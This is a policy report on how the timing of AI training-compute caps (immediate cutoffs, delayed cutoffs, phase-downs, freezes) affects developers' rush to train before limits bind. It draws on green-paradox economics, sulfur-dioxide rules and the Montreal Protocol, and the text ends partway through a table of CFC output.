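# Sudden Cutoffs and Gradual Phase-Downs for AI Compute Caps

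## What a compute cap is and the ways it can take effect

A compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such caps to keep developers from building systems that nobody can control, and several have published figures or draft treaty texts. They discuss in detail how low the limit should be and how inspectors would check it, but write much less about timing. A cap can take effect all at once, or it can tighten in steps on set dates, as the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals did. The choice affects what developers do in the meantime, because a company that sees a limit coming may train earlier or on a larger scale than it had planned. This report calls that response anticipatory racing.

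### What the cap counts

Training turns a blank model into a useful one. Computers repeatedly run the model on examples, compare its output with a target and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip or data centre does each second. A small cluster of chips can reach a large total in FLOP if it runs for long enough.

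In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed would need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. Together, the 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, 10^25 in a little over a day and 10^27 in just under four months.

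The cap applies to each training run separately. It does not limit how many chips a company owns or how many models it trains below the cap. This differs from a quota on a chemical, which limits the total that a firm or country may make.

Caps limit compute rather than capability mostly for practical reasons. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate in advance how many FLOP the training will use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. Compute can also be tracked physically, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that very few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to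 Catch a GPU*, count three makers of high-bandwidth memory, one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML) and one company (TSMC) that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

A drawback of compute caps is that compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Algorithmic progress means that better methods reach the same capability with less training compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. The effective cap accounts for this by multiplying the cap in FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Scher and colleagues use a gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after one year, allow models as capable as those that required 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the cap took effect. Chips also keep improving. The unused capacity for fast progress that builds up while a limit holds is called the overhang.

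### The proposed limits and the largest known runs

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, and the other four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The four with numbers are the MIRI draft, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Three of these set a forbidden level and a lower one above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

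| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Forbidden cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The speed limits in the last column can constrain a cluster before the FLOP cap does. A cluster running non-stop would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 10^19 FLOP/s, and just under four months at 10^20 FLOP/s.

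One entry is less firm than it looks, because Al Ramiah and colleagues' own paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, though, so the stricter reading may well be the intended one. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) does propose a prohibition, under which no general AI system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 would be allowed without a guarantee of safety. A model would count as more powerful if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, if it has more than 10^12 parameters, or if its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4.

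How severe these limits are depends on how much compute developers already use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds large models by checking new releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular open models, so it misses runs that companies keep to themselves. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay on the arithmetic of training, cites a newer and higher figure, an October 2026 New York Times count of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

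A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. It would stop developers from repeating runs that were only near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and they counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would be a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute, a gap equal to about two and a half years of growth at the rate Epoch AI measured.

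A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not forbid any training run known so far, though the largest is almost exactly that size. When Miotti and colleagues published the figure in April 2025, it was well above the compute that developers were using. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, had come out two months earlier. Epoch AI projected from the same data that there would be around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

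More training compute does not always mean a more capable model, however. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) quotes the statement and takes it as bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Even so, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would stop OpenAI from exceeding its largest run, while Anthropic, a close competitor, could still scale up most of its models tenfold.

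### Four schedules

Any timetable for a cap has the same few parts. The announcement is the day developers learn that a limit is coming. It may come well before governments sign a treaty, since they could hardly negotiate one in secret. The baseline is the past level of activity from which regulators measure cuts. For a compute cap, the natural choice is the largest run completed by a given date. Each limit has a notice period, which is the time between its announcement and the day it takes effect. The final cap is the lowest limit in the schedule, and it may be the only one.

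Suppose the largest completed run used 10^27 FLOP and governments want a final cap of 10^25 FLOP. The dates below are invented for the example.

| Schedule | At the announcement | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cutoff | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Delayed cutoff | no limit | no limit | 10^25 |
| Phase-down | no limit | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Freeze followed by cuts | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

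A cutoff imposes the final cap in one step. An immediate cutoff takes effect on the day it is announced, while a delayed cutoff takes effect on a later date, with no limit until then. A phase-down reaches the final cap in steps on scheduled dates. A freeze is an initial cap set at the size of the largest training run already completed. In this report, the freeze takes effect immediately and the scheduled cuts follow.

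All four schedules end at 10^25 FLOP within two years, so any difference in safety between them comes from what developers do before then and whether governments carry out the later steps. The phase-down and the freeze followed by cuts include the same cuts and differ only in the first twelve months, when a company under the plain phase-down may still train a model of any size. A freeze at the size of the industry's largest training run also restricts companies unevenly, as Anthropic's figures suggest, because every company except the one that did that run can still do larger runs than it has so far.

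A schedule also has to specify what happens to models trained above the cap before it took effect. Allowing their continued use is called grandfathering. Under a generous grandfathering rule, a model trained in the last unrestricted month keeps its value for years, which is a large part of why developers would rush to train before the cap starts.

A regulator could also set the cap near today's frontier and raise it slightly every day. This would slow growth without ending it, and would avoid the sudden jump from the overhang when a pause ends. Developers would have a reason to wait until a run became legal, rather than rush to start it before a falling cap made it illegal, possibly for good.

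Rising limits can also depend on milestones instead of dates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one such proposal, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made in November 2026. Each lab would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and on other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan rates loss highly as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For example, it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

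### How the MIRI draft brings its limits in

The MIRI draft is a full treaty text with fifteen articles. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of the size of GPT-6 Astra's run, and contains no phase-in date. The ban would take effect as soon as the agreement entered into force, so it is an immediate cutoff apart from any notice the negotiations gave. Scher and colleagues defend a limit below current practice by citing arms control precedents such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

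For smaller runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and could use only techniques on an approved list.

Older models are partly grandfathered. Developers have openly released the weights (the trained parameters) of many models above the cap, and nobody can stop people from running them. Scher and colleagues accept this but would forbid training such a model further with more than 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large modifications. This works only if the cap takes effect before someone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by being run. After that, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which Scher and colleagues expect to take more invasive measures.

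Under the draft, the cap could apply for up to four months before inspectors knew where all the chips were, because governments would have 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues consider doing this in stages, for example with 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. They warn that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret sites. The same concern could apply to a cap that falls in steps, although the stages they discuss affect only inspection and leave the 10^24 limit unchanged.

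The limit could still change later, mainly to keep up with better algorithms. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

An appendix to the draft describes six stages, which are diplomatic steps towards a single limit. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and some sharing of information, then tell each other in advance about major training runs, then negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it. The 10^24 cap would take effect in the fourth stage, and the last two concern the safe development of superintelligence. The stages have no intermediate caps, so they are not a phase-down. They also have no dates, and Scher and colleagues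 offer them as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. For developers, the first three stages would amount to a notice period of unknown length.

None of this is a dated phase-down, and the other proposals don't include one either. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists at most one forbidden level of training compute for each proposal, and PauseAI's text has no dated steps. Someone may have published a timetable of falling caps elsewhere, but among the main proposals, phasing down compute is so far an idea borrowed from the regulation of other goods.

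### Where things stand in December 2026

No international compute cap is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The closest proposal in the US Congress is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the publication Transformer in December 2026, the act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

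A limit on the speed of growth is a kind of rising cap, but it would apply to models' capabilities, regardless of their training compute. The delay is still relevant to the timing of a compute cap. If the growth limits are among the measures that start late, developers would have a year and a half to train whatever they could afford, knowing that the government might soon slow them down.

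## How notice and step size affect the rush to train

The eighteen months of notice in the SAFE AI Act would benefit some developers more than others. The benefit depends on how valuable a model above the coming limit would be, how much it would cost to train one early, and how much training a company's chips can do before the limit takes effect. These three factors also determine whether a phase-down causes more or less rushing to train before the limits than a cutoff does.

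### What a developer weighs

Without a cap, competitors would need only about five months to match a model trained with twice the compute of any other, at the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute. Once a cap takes effect, nobody may train a model above it, so competitors can catch up with a larger model trained earlier only through better methods. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and that the cap stays fixed. A model trained with C FLOP then stays ahead of models trained at a cap of L FLOP for ln(C/L) / ln 3 years, which is 2.1 years for a model at ten times the cap and 4.2 years for one at a hundred times the cap.

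Each doubling of the early run adds the same seven and a half months to the lead, so the tenth month of a rush adds far less than the first. The formula is rough, since a model's quality depends on more than compute, and a cap might itself slow the improvement of methods, though probably only modestly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past improvements in methods and the compute each one took. A limit as low as the compute used for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them.

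This analysis assumes grandfathering, which lets developers keep using models trained before the cap. Few companies would hurry to train a model that they had to withdraw when the cap took effect. A developer unsure whether its model will be grandfathered has to discount the years of lead by the chance of losing the model. Doubt about whether the cap will arrive matters less, because a model trained early is still useful without a cap, and the company loses only the extra money it spent to train it sooner.

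That cost can be large. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that divides its compute among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. In Gan's scenario, half goes to capabilities, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers, so a lab that wants to speed up must take chips from paying users or from safety work. Extra chips also bring diminishing returns. In one of Gan's examples, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its speed, which means that finishing the same work in half the time takes twice as much compute in total. (Better models also speed up research in Gan's model, which offsets some of this.)

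The same work would take a smaller share of a lab's compute if the lab waited. Compute in Gan's scenario doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original research path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. At Scher and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, a run done six months early also gets about 40 percent less out of every FLOP, because it uses older methods.

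Time and chips limit what even a determined company can do. A company can use a notice period to add new capacity only if the period is longer than construction takes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to put the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre at around 4 months and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build at 12 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. These times may be a little short, because Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it.

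So with less than four months' notice, developers would have only the chips they already have and the sites they are about to finish. Between four months and a year, only the fastest builders could add more capacity, and after that a gigawatt site becomes possible. Companies could also rent chips, but this mostly moves capacity from one company to another. Finke uses the same build times to recommend that any state withdrawing from a treaty give four months' notice, so that the remaining members have time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just started building.

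Advance notice of a cap can also discourage companies from building new clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that bigger projects face longer waits for chips, data centres and chip factories, and suggests that companies could scale up tenfold at a time, deciding after each stage whether to continue. If a company knows when it makes that decision that a cap will take effect before its next cluster is ready, it has one less reason to build the cluster. It might still go ahead, because it could use the chips to serve customers.

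### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer has 100,000 H100-class chips that together deliver 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about half their top speed if one H100 counts as 10^15 FLOP/s. (Scher and colleagues' figures imply twice this speed per chip, which would double the amount of training below.) The developer can do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training a month. The final cap is 10^25 FLOP, which the cluster can reach in a little over two days. For now, the example assumes that the developer uses every chip for training and adds none.

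The phase-down in the example has no limit before month 6, a limit of 10^26 from month 6, and a limit of 10^25 from month 24. The table compares it with cutoffs on four dates.

| Schedule | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Further runs possible by month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cutoff | 10^25 | 314 of 10^25 |
| Cutoff at month 6 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 236 of 10^25 |
| Cutoff at month 12 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 157 of 10^25 |
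| Cutoff at month 24 | 3.2 × 10^27 | none |
| Phase-down at months 6 and 24 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 23 of 10^26 |

Whether the phase-down looks strict or lax depends on the cutoff it is compared with. Compared with a cutoff at month 24, which has the same end date, the phase-down only adds restrictions, and the developer's largest run is a quarter of the size. Compared with an immediate cutoff or one at month 6, it only adds permissions. The month-6 cutoff allows the same first run but forbids the 23 runs of 10^26 that the phase-down allows afterward.

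People who argue for or against phase-downs in general often make one of these two comparisons without saying so. Supporters compare a phase-down with a cutoff on the date of its last step, critics compare it with a cutoff now, and each group is right about its own comparison.

The phase-down is harder to compare with a cutoff at month 12, because it starts earlier and ends later. It halves the largest run, from 1.6 × 10^27 to 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and forbids anything above 10^26 FLOP during the six months before the cutoff would take effect. It then allows runs of 10^26 FLOP for a year after the cutoff would have stopped them, which is enough time for 15 runs. These runs can also use later methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP just before month 24 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the efficiency of month 6, or two thirds of the 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP run. A developer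 that missed the first rush could therefore nearly catch up, whereas under the cutoff it would have no chance of doing so for years. Which outcome is safer depends on what the large and medium-sized models can do.

By the formula above, halving the largest run shortens the leader's advantage over models at the final cap only from about 4.6 years to 4.0. The halving might still matter a great deal if danger depends on crossing a particular level of capability.

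Early dates look better if the developer's fleet can grow than if it is fixed. If capacity doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the developer can train a run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by month 6 and 3.4 × 10^27 by month 12, so the second six months of notice triple the largest run, whereas with a fixed fleet they would double it. A new cluster has a similar effect. Suppose the developer responds to the announcement by building a second cluster of the same size in four months, matching the fastest build on record. A cutoff at month 12 then permits a run of 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, two thirds more than with the first cluster alone, while a first step at month 6 permits 1.05 × 10^27, one third more. If the second cluster took a year to build, it would add nothing to either run.

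The numbers are upper limits, because no company would spend twelve months on one run with its methods fixed at the start and its customers cut off. A developer that gave the run half of its chips would reach half the size, and one that wanted to use the best methods would experiment for some months before starting. If a limit lets developers complete any run they began before the deadline, they will hurry to start runs rather than to finish them, and may start very long ones.

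### Dividing one cut into several

Suppose regulators want to lower the limit by D factors of ten, so D is 2 for a fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP. They can make one cut or k equal cuts of D/k. The total amount of racing depends on how the size of each rush (the compute that developers bring forward) varies with the size of the coming cut.

Suppose the rush to train is a times the size of the cut. If a total cut of D is split into k equal steps, each step sets off a rush of aD/k. The k rushes add up to aD, the same total as for a single cut.

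Splitting a cut into steps can still lower the cost of haste. If that cost rises with the square of the rush, as in Gan's example of diminishing returns to chips, each of k steps costs c(aD/k)^2, for a total of ca^2D^2/k. This is 1/k of the cost of a single cut, or a quarter with four steps. If the cost takes the form of skipped safety tests, four small rushes do less harm than one big one. But if developers pay it in money, steps make racing cheaper and so weaken a deterrent.

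A rush also has a fixed cost, F, that does not depend on its size, such as the cost of renegotiating contracts for chips or postponing a product. When the benefit of each extra unit of early training is proportional to the cut, and the cost of haste rises with the square of the rush, the most a developer can gain by rushing, before subtracting F, is proportional to the square of the cut. If that gain is G for a single cut, it is only G/k^2 for each of k equal steps, and developers don't rush once it is less than F. If G is ten times F, three steps still cause three rushes, because the gain from each is slightly more than F, but four steps cause none.

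More generally, if racing is proportional to the size of the cut raised to the power n, then k equal steps cause k^(1−n) times as much racing as a single cut. Steps therefore reduce racing when n is above 1 and increase it when n is below 1. At n = 1/2, for example, four steps cause twice as much racing as a single cut.

At n = 0, developers race equally hard whatever the size of the cut, so k steps bring k full rushes. This could happen if each step sets off a new contest by freezing the developers' ranking, so that whoever leads on the day it takes effect stays ahead. In a simple contest model, two equal rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Together they spend half the prize's value. Four contests for the same prize would lead to four times as much spending as one. But a lead that lasts only until the next step is worth less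 than a permanent one, and if each of the four prizes is worth a quarter as much, total spending is the same as in a single contest for the full prize.

Work on AI races gives some reasons to expect that smaller contests are easier to restrain. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause becomes more stable as the winner's advantage shrinks, and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can win widens the range in which a pause makes sense. However, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies learn about a rival's new model only after a delay, and a longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead in secret before others respond. A small step would not help much if competitors suspected one another of hidden runs.

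The effect of notice also depends on how far apart competitors are. Gan reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A year's notice therefore gives the second-placed developer hope of taking first place, so the leader has to race to stay ahead. With one or two months' notice, the ranking is already more or less settled.

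This derivation may not fully apply to a cap on single training runs, because it treats each step as a separate event, while developers would know the whole schedule. With full grandfathering, a company that trains a large model before the first step knows that its lead will grow as the limit falls further. Its incentive to rush therefore depends on the whole cut, D, not just the first step. In the worked example, the developer has almost as much reason to race before month 6 as it would before a cutoff at month 6. Dividing the cut reduces the first rush only if later steps are uncertain or if developers must retire old models as the limit falls.

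Later steps should cause less of a rush among the leading developers, because each limit also caps the size of the runs they can do before the next one. Between months 6 and 24, the developer in the example can train nothing above 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size takes it 23 days, so it only has to leave that much time at the end for a last run with the newest methods. The second step would put pressure on smaller companies instead. A developer with 10,000 chips would need nearly eight months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. One with 1,000 chips would need more than six years, so it would have to rent or buy more chips before month 24 or give up on the run. There would probably be one big rush among the leaders before the first step and weaker rushes among smaller developers before each later step. A freeze on the day of the announcement would prevent most of the leaders' rush as well.

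### The green paradox

Economists have studied a similar problem with fossil fuels. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) starts with an oil owner's choice between selling a barrel today and earning interest on the money, or keeping it in the ground and selling it at next year's price. A policy that makes next year's sale less profitable makes selling today more attractive. Sinn compares the market to a system of connected pipes with several pistons, where pressing all the pistons equally moves nothing, but pressing one harder than the others pushes the contents elsewhere. Climate policies that tighten over time reduce future profits the most, so they can raise emissions now. Sinn calls such outcomes green policy paradoxes, and the idea later became known as the green paradox.

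Sinn also finds that a tax leaves the timing of extraction unchanged if the tax per barrel rises at the discount rate (the rate at which owners mark down future income), because its present value is then the same on every date. With a discount rate of 5 percent, for example, a tax of $10 this year and $10.50 next year would not change when owners sell, while $12 next year would bring sales forward. A compute cap acts like a tax that jumps overnight from zero to infinity on every run above the limit. That is faster than any discount rate, so each step meets Sinn's condition for a rush, at least for the runs it forbids. A cap that rises over time would have the opposite effect. Jus and Meier (2012), in *Announcing is Bad, Delaying is Worse*, conclude that only a policy that becomes laxer over time slows extraction.

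High costs weaken the incentive to rush. Sinn notes that producing a barrel of oil cost only about 15 percent of its price in 2006, and that with high enough extraction costs, a rising tax could even reduce early extraction. A company that trains a frontier model gives up a good deal of what it could otherwise earn from its chips, so oil is an extreme comparison.

Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf (2008), in *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity*, study a case closer to a compute cap: a limit on emissions that governments announce before they enforce it. The *abundance effect* arises because the stock of fuel is fixed. Owners cannot sell as much as they planned while the limit binds, so they sell the remainder before and after. In the model, fuel use jumps on the day of the announcement and drops on the day of enforcement. The *ordering effect* appears when there are two fuels, one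 dirtier than the other. It is then better to burn the dirty fuel first and save the clean one for the period under the limit.

Only the ordering effect carries over fully to compute. Oil left in the ground can be extracted later, but unused chip time is lost, and a developer cannot use next year's chip time now. In the worked example, the cluster performs about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP over 24 months under every schedule, but the developer does its largest runs first and leaves smaller models and experiments, which the cap still allows, until afterwards. A weaker abundance effect appears if companies stock up on chips or spend investors' money sooner than they had planned.

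*Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010) shows that announcing a carbon tax can increase fossil energy use before the tax begins, even if fossil fuel is not scarce. In the paper's model, households expect the tax to make energy expensive and lower output, so they save more and build up capital beforehand. Because capital and energy work together in production, the extra capital uses more fossil energy until the tax arrives. The result holds even when nobody knows the date of the tax. Companies could also build up capital, in the form of data centres, ahead of a compute cap. Their reason would be different, since the households want to keep their consumption steady, whereas a developer wants a model that nobody else will be allowed to train. Extra data centres would remain useful under a cap for serving customers and for many small runs, so building them early is less risky.

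Postponing a policy can make the rush worse. Jus and Meier find that owners extract more by every point in time when governments announce a policy for one date and then postpone it than when they announce the later date from the start. Owners rush to meet the false deadline and then speed up again. Only the effect on construction carries over to compute, since clusters that companies hurried to finish for the first date are ready to use during the extra time. A phase-down has more dates that can slip than a cutoff does, but delaying one of several steps gives developers less than postponing a whole cap.

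### What coal plants did before the Acid Rain Program

The best-known test of these ideas comes from American power plants. In November 1990 the United States passed a law limiting emissions of sulfur dioxide, which comes mostly from burning coal. The limits took effect in January 1995 for the dirtiest plants (263 generating units) and in 2000 for the others. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) used records of coal deliveries to test three predictions about the years between the law's passage and the start of the limits: coal would become cheaper, plants would burn more of it, and they would switch to coal with more sulfur. The study compared the affected plants with others in the same states that were already under stricter rules or would face the new limits only later.

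As predicted, coal on the spot market, where plants buy for prompt delivery, was 9 percent cheaper in 1990–92 than in the three years before, and the discount for high-sulfur coal grew by about 40 percent. But the dirtiest plants as a group did not burn significantly more coal than the comparison plants. Only those that bought over 40 percent of their coal on the spot market burned significantly more, by roughly 15 percent relative to the rest of the group. From 1991, plants bought cleaner rather than dirtier coal on the spot market, and the shift was larger in states where regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plan in advance.

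Di Maria and colleagues suggest several reasons why plants responded weakly despite the incentive to rush. Four years was too short to justify expanding an old plant, most plants were already running near full capacity, and coal contracts lasted about ten years on average. Many state and local rules also limited what plants could do.

A second study of the same program reached a different result. Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf (2012), in *Absolute abundance and relative scarcity*, the journal version of the 2008 model, report that the abundance and ordering effects were both statistically and economically significant. Two of the three also worked on the first study. Because the two studies conflict, the coal case neither establishes the green paradox nor rules it out. The finding about spot-market plants is probably the most useful one for compute, since it links the rush to flexibility.

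AI developers have more flexibility than coal plants did. Their chips may be just as busy as the plants were, but developers can move them from serving customers to training within days, and can do a bigger run without new equipment if they are prepared to wait. The gain is also much larger, because a developer that trained a large model would keep it, while a power plant that burned more cheap coal in 1993 had nothing left of it in 1995. However, regulators could copy the compliance plans by requiring developers to submit their training plans for approval as soon as a cap was announced, so that developers spent the notice period preparing for the limit.

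### Limits per run and annual budgets

Unlike the limits in the fossil-fuel models and the sulfur rules, a compute cap doesn't restrict the total. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per run, the developer in the example could still do 157 runs a year. None of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limits a company's annual compute.

An annual compute budget, unlike a limit per run, would prevent large models only if it were very small. Suppose the same developer received a budget of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for the first year, which is all its chips can do, and half of that for the second. It could use the whole second-year budget on a single run of 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP, about eighty times the final cap in the example. But the budget would restrict everything else that uses the same chips, including the experiments that improve methods, which a limit per run hardly affects.

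The two kinds of limit also produce different rushes. Annual quotas encourage stockpiling. Importers bought HFC refrigerants ahead of each cut, for example, but such stockpiles eventually run out. Use does not deplete a model trained above the cap before the cap takes effect. If a budget let developers carry unused compute forward, they could manage it over time, much as oil owners manage their reserves. This can help, and Smulders and colleagues count early cuts made to save up credits as a favourable effect of announcing a policy. But if a government based each company's budget on its past use, the companies that had used the most compute by the baseline date would get the largest budgets.

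Some proposals go further than limits per run. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots and sell tradable permits to companies. Companies could not get around this cap by splitting their training into smaller runs, but they would have a strong reason to buy chips before the permits became compulsory.

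A limit on a cluster's speed also limits how much compute it can perform in a year. At Miotti and colleagues' ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, a data centre could perform at most 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If this ceiling took effect on the day of the announcement, with the cutoff following at month 12, the largest run in the example would fall from 1.6 × 10^27 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is smaller than the phase-down allows. However, a company might spread one run over several clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues see this problem with limits on how many chips can be linked together, and recommend using such limits only alongside a system that tracks total compute over time. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would at least help inspectors find the clusters, since both start licensing or monitoring at a hundredth of the speed they forbid.

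Governments could also limit the share of compute that goes into new models. Gan discusses an example from the AI Futures Project in which at least 70 percent of a company's compute must serve customers and at least 25 percent must go to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. For the developer in the example, that would allow about 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP over a full year of notice, one twentieth of what the delayed cutoff allows. Inspectors would have to check how companies used their chips as well as how many they had, and a company rushing to train would have an incentive to report its training as something else.

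## CFC production before and during the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of certain chemicals a country may make and use each year, so it is closer to an annual compute budget than to a cap on single training runs. But its limits tightened in steps on set dates, and industry production figures run from decades before the first step to several years after the last. These figures allow a rough check on whether producers rushed to make more before the limits tightened.

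Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. The gases are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols in 1978. International negotiations began in 1982, and in 1985 governments pledged to meet again in 1987 and agree on binding limits.

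### The 1987 schedule

Twenty-four nations signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. The treaty, as published in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and sets every limit as a percentage of what a country made and used in 1986. From July 1989 a country could not exceed its 1986 level. The limit would fall to 80 percent in July 1993 and to 50 percent in July 1998. The freeze began 21 months after the signing, and producers had nearly eleven years' notice of the last cut.

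The limits applied to the five gases together, each weighted by its power to destroy ozone. A ton of CFC-11 counted as 1 and a ton of CFC-115 as 0.6, so producers could change the mix as long as the weighted total stayed under the limit. Separate limits covered production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country could exceed its production limit by 10 percent (15 percent from 1998) to supply developing countries or to take over output from another country.

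Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could follow the same schedule ten years late. Their baseline was their average use in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Because the baseline period was still eight years away, a government could raise its baseline by encouraging CFC use in the meantime, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person. By comparison, Americans used 0.84 kilograms each in 1985, according to *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989), a legal analysis of the treaty.

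### How the limits tightened

Governments revised the schedule before making any of the original cuts. In London in June 1990, they agreed to halve CFCs by 1995 and end them by 2000. The text, in the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), also scheduled a review in 1992 with the stated aim of speeding up the cuts. That review took place in Copenhagen. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) set a limit of 25 percent from January 1994 and zero from January 1996, with exemptions for uses that governments agreed were essential.

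The table shows the limits for developed countries under each version of the Protocol. The last column shows the actual output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. It is calculated from AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, an industry count that covers the main Western and Japanese producers. All figures are percentages of the 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 schedule | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Actual output |
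|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 | 48 |
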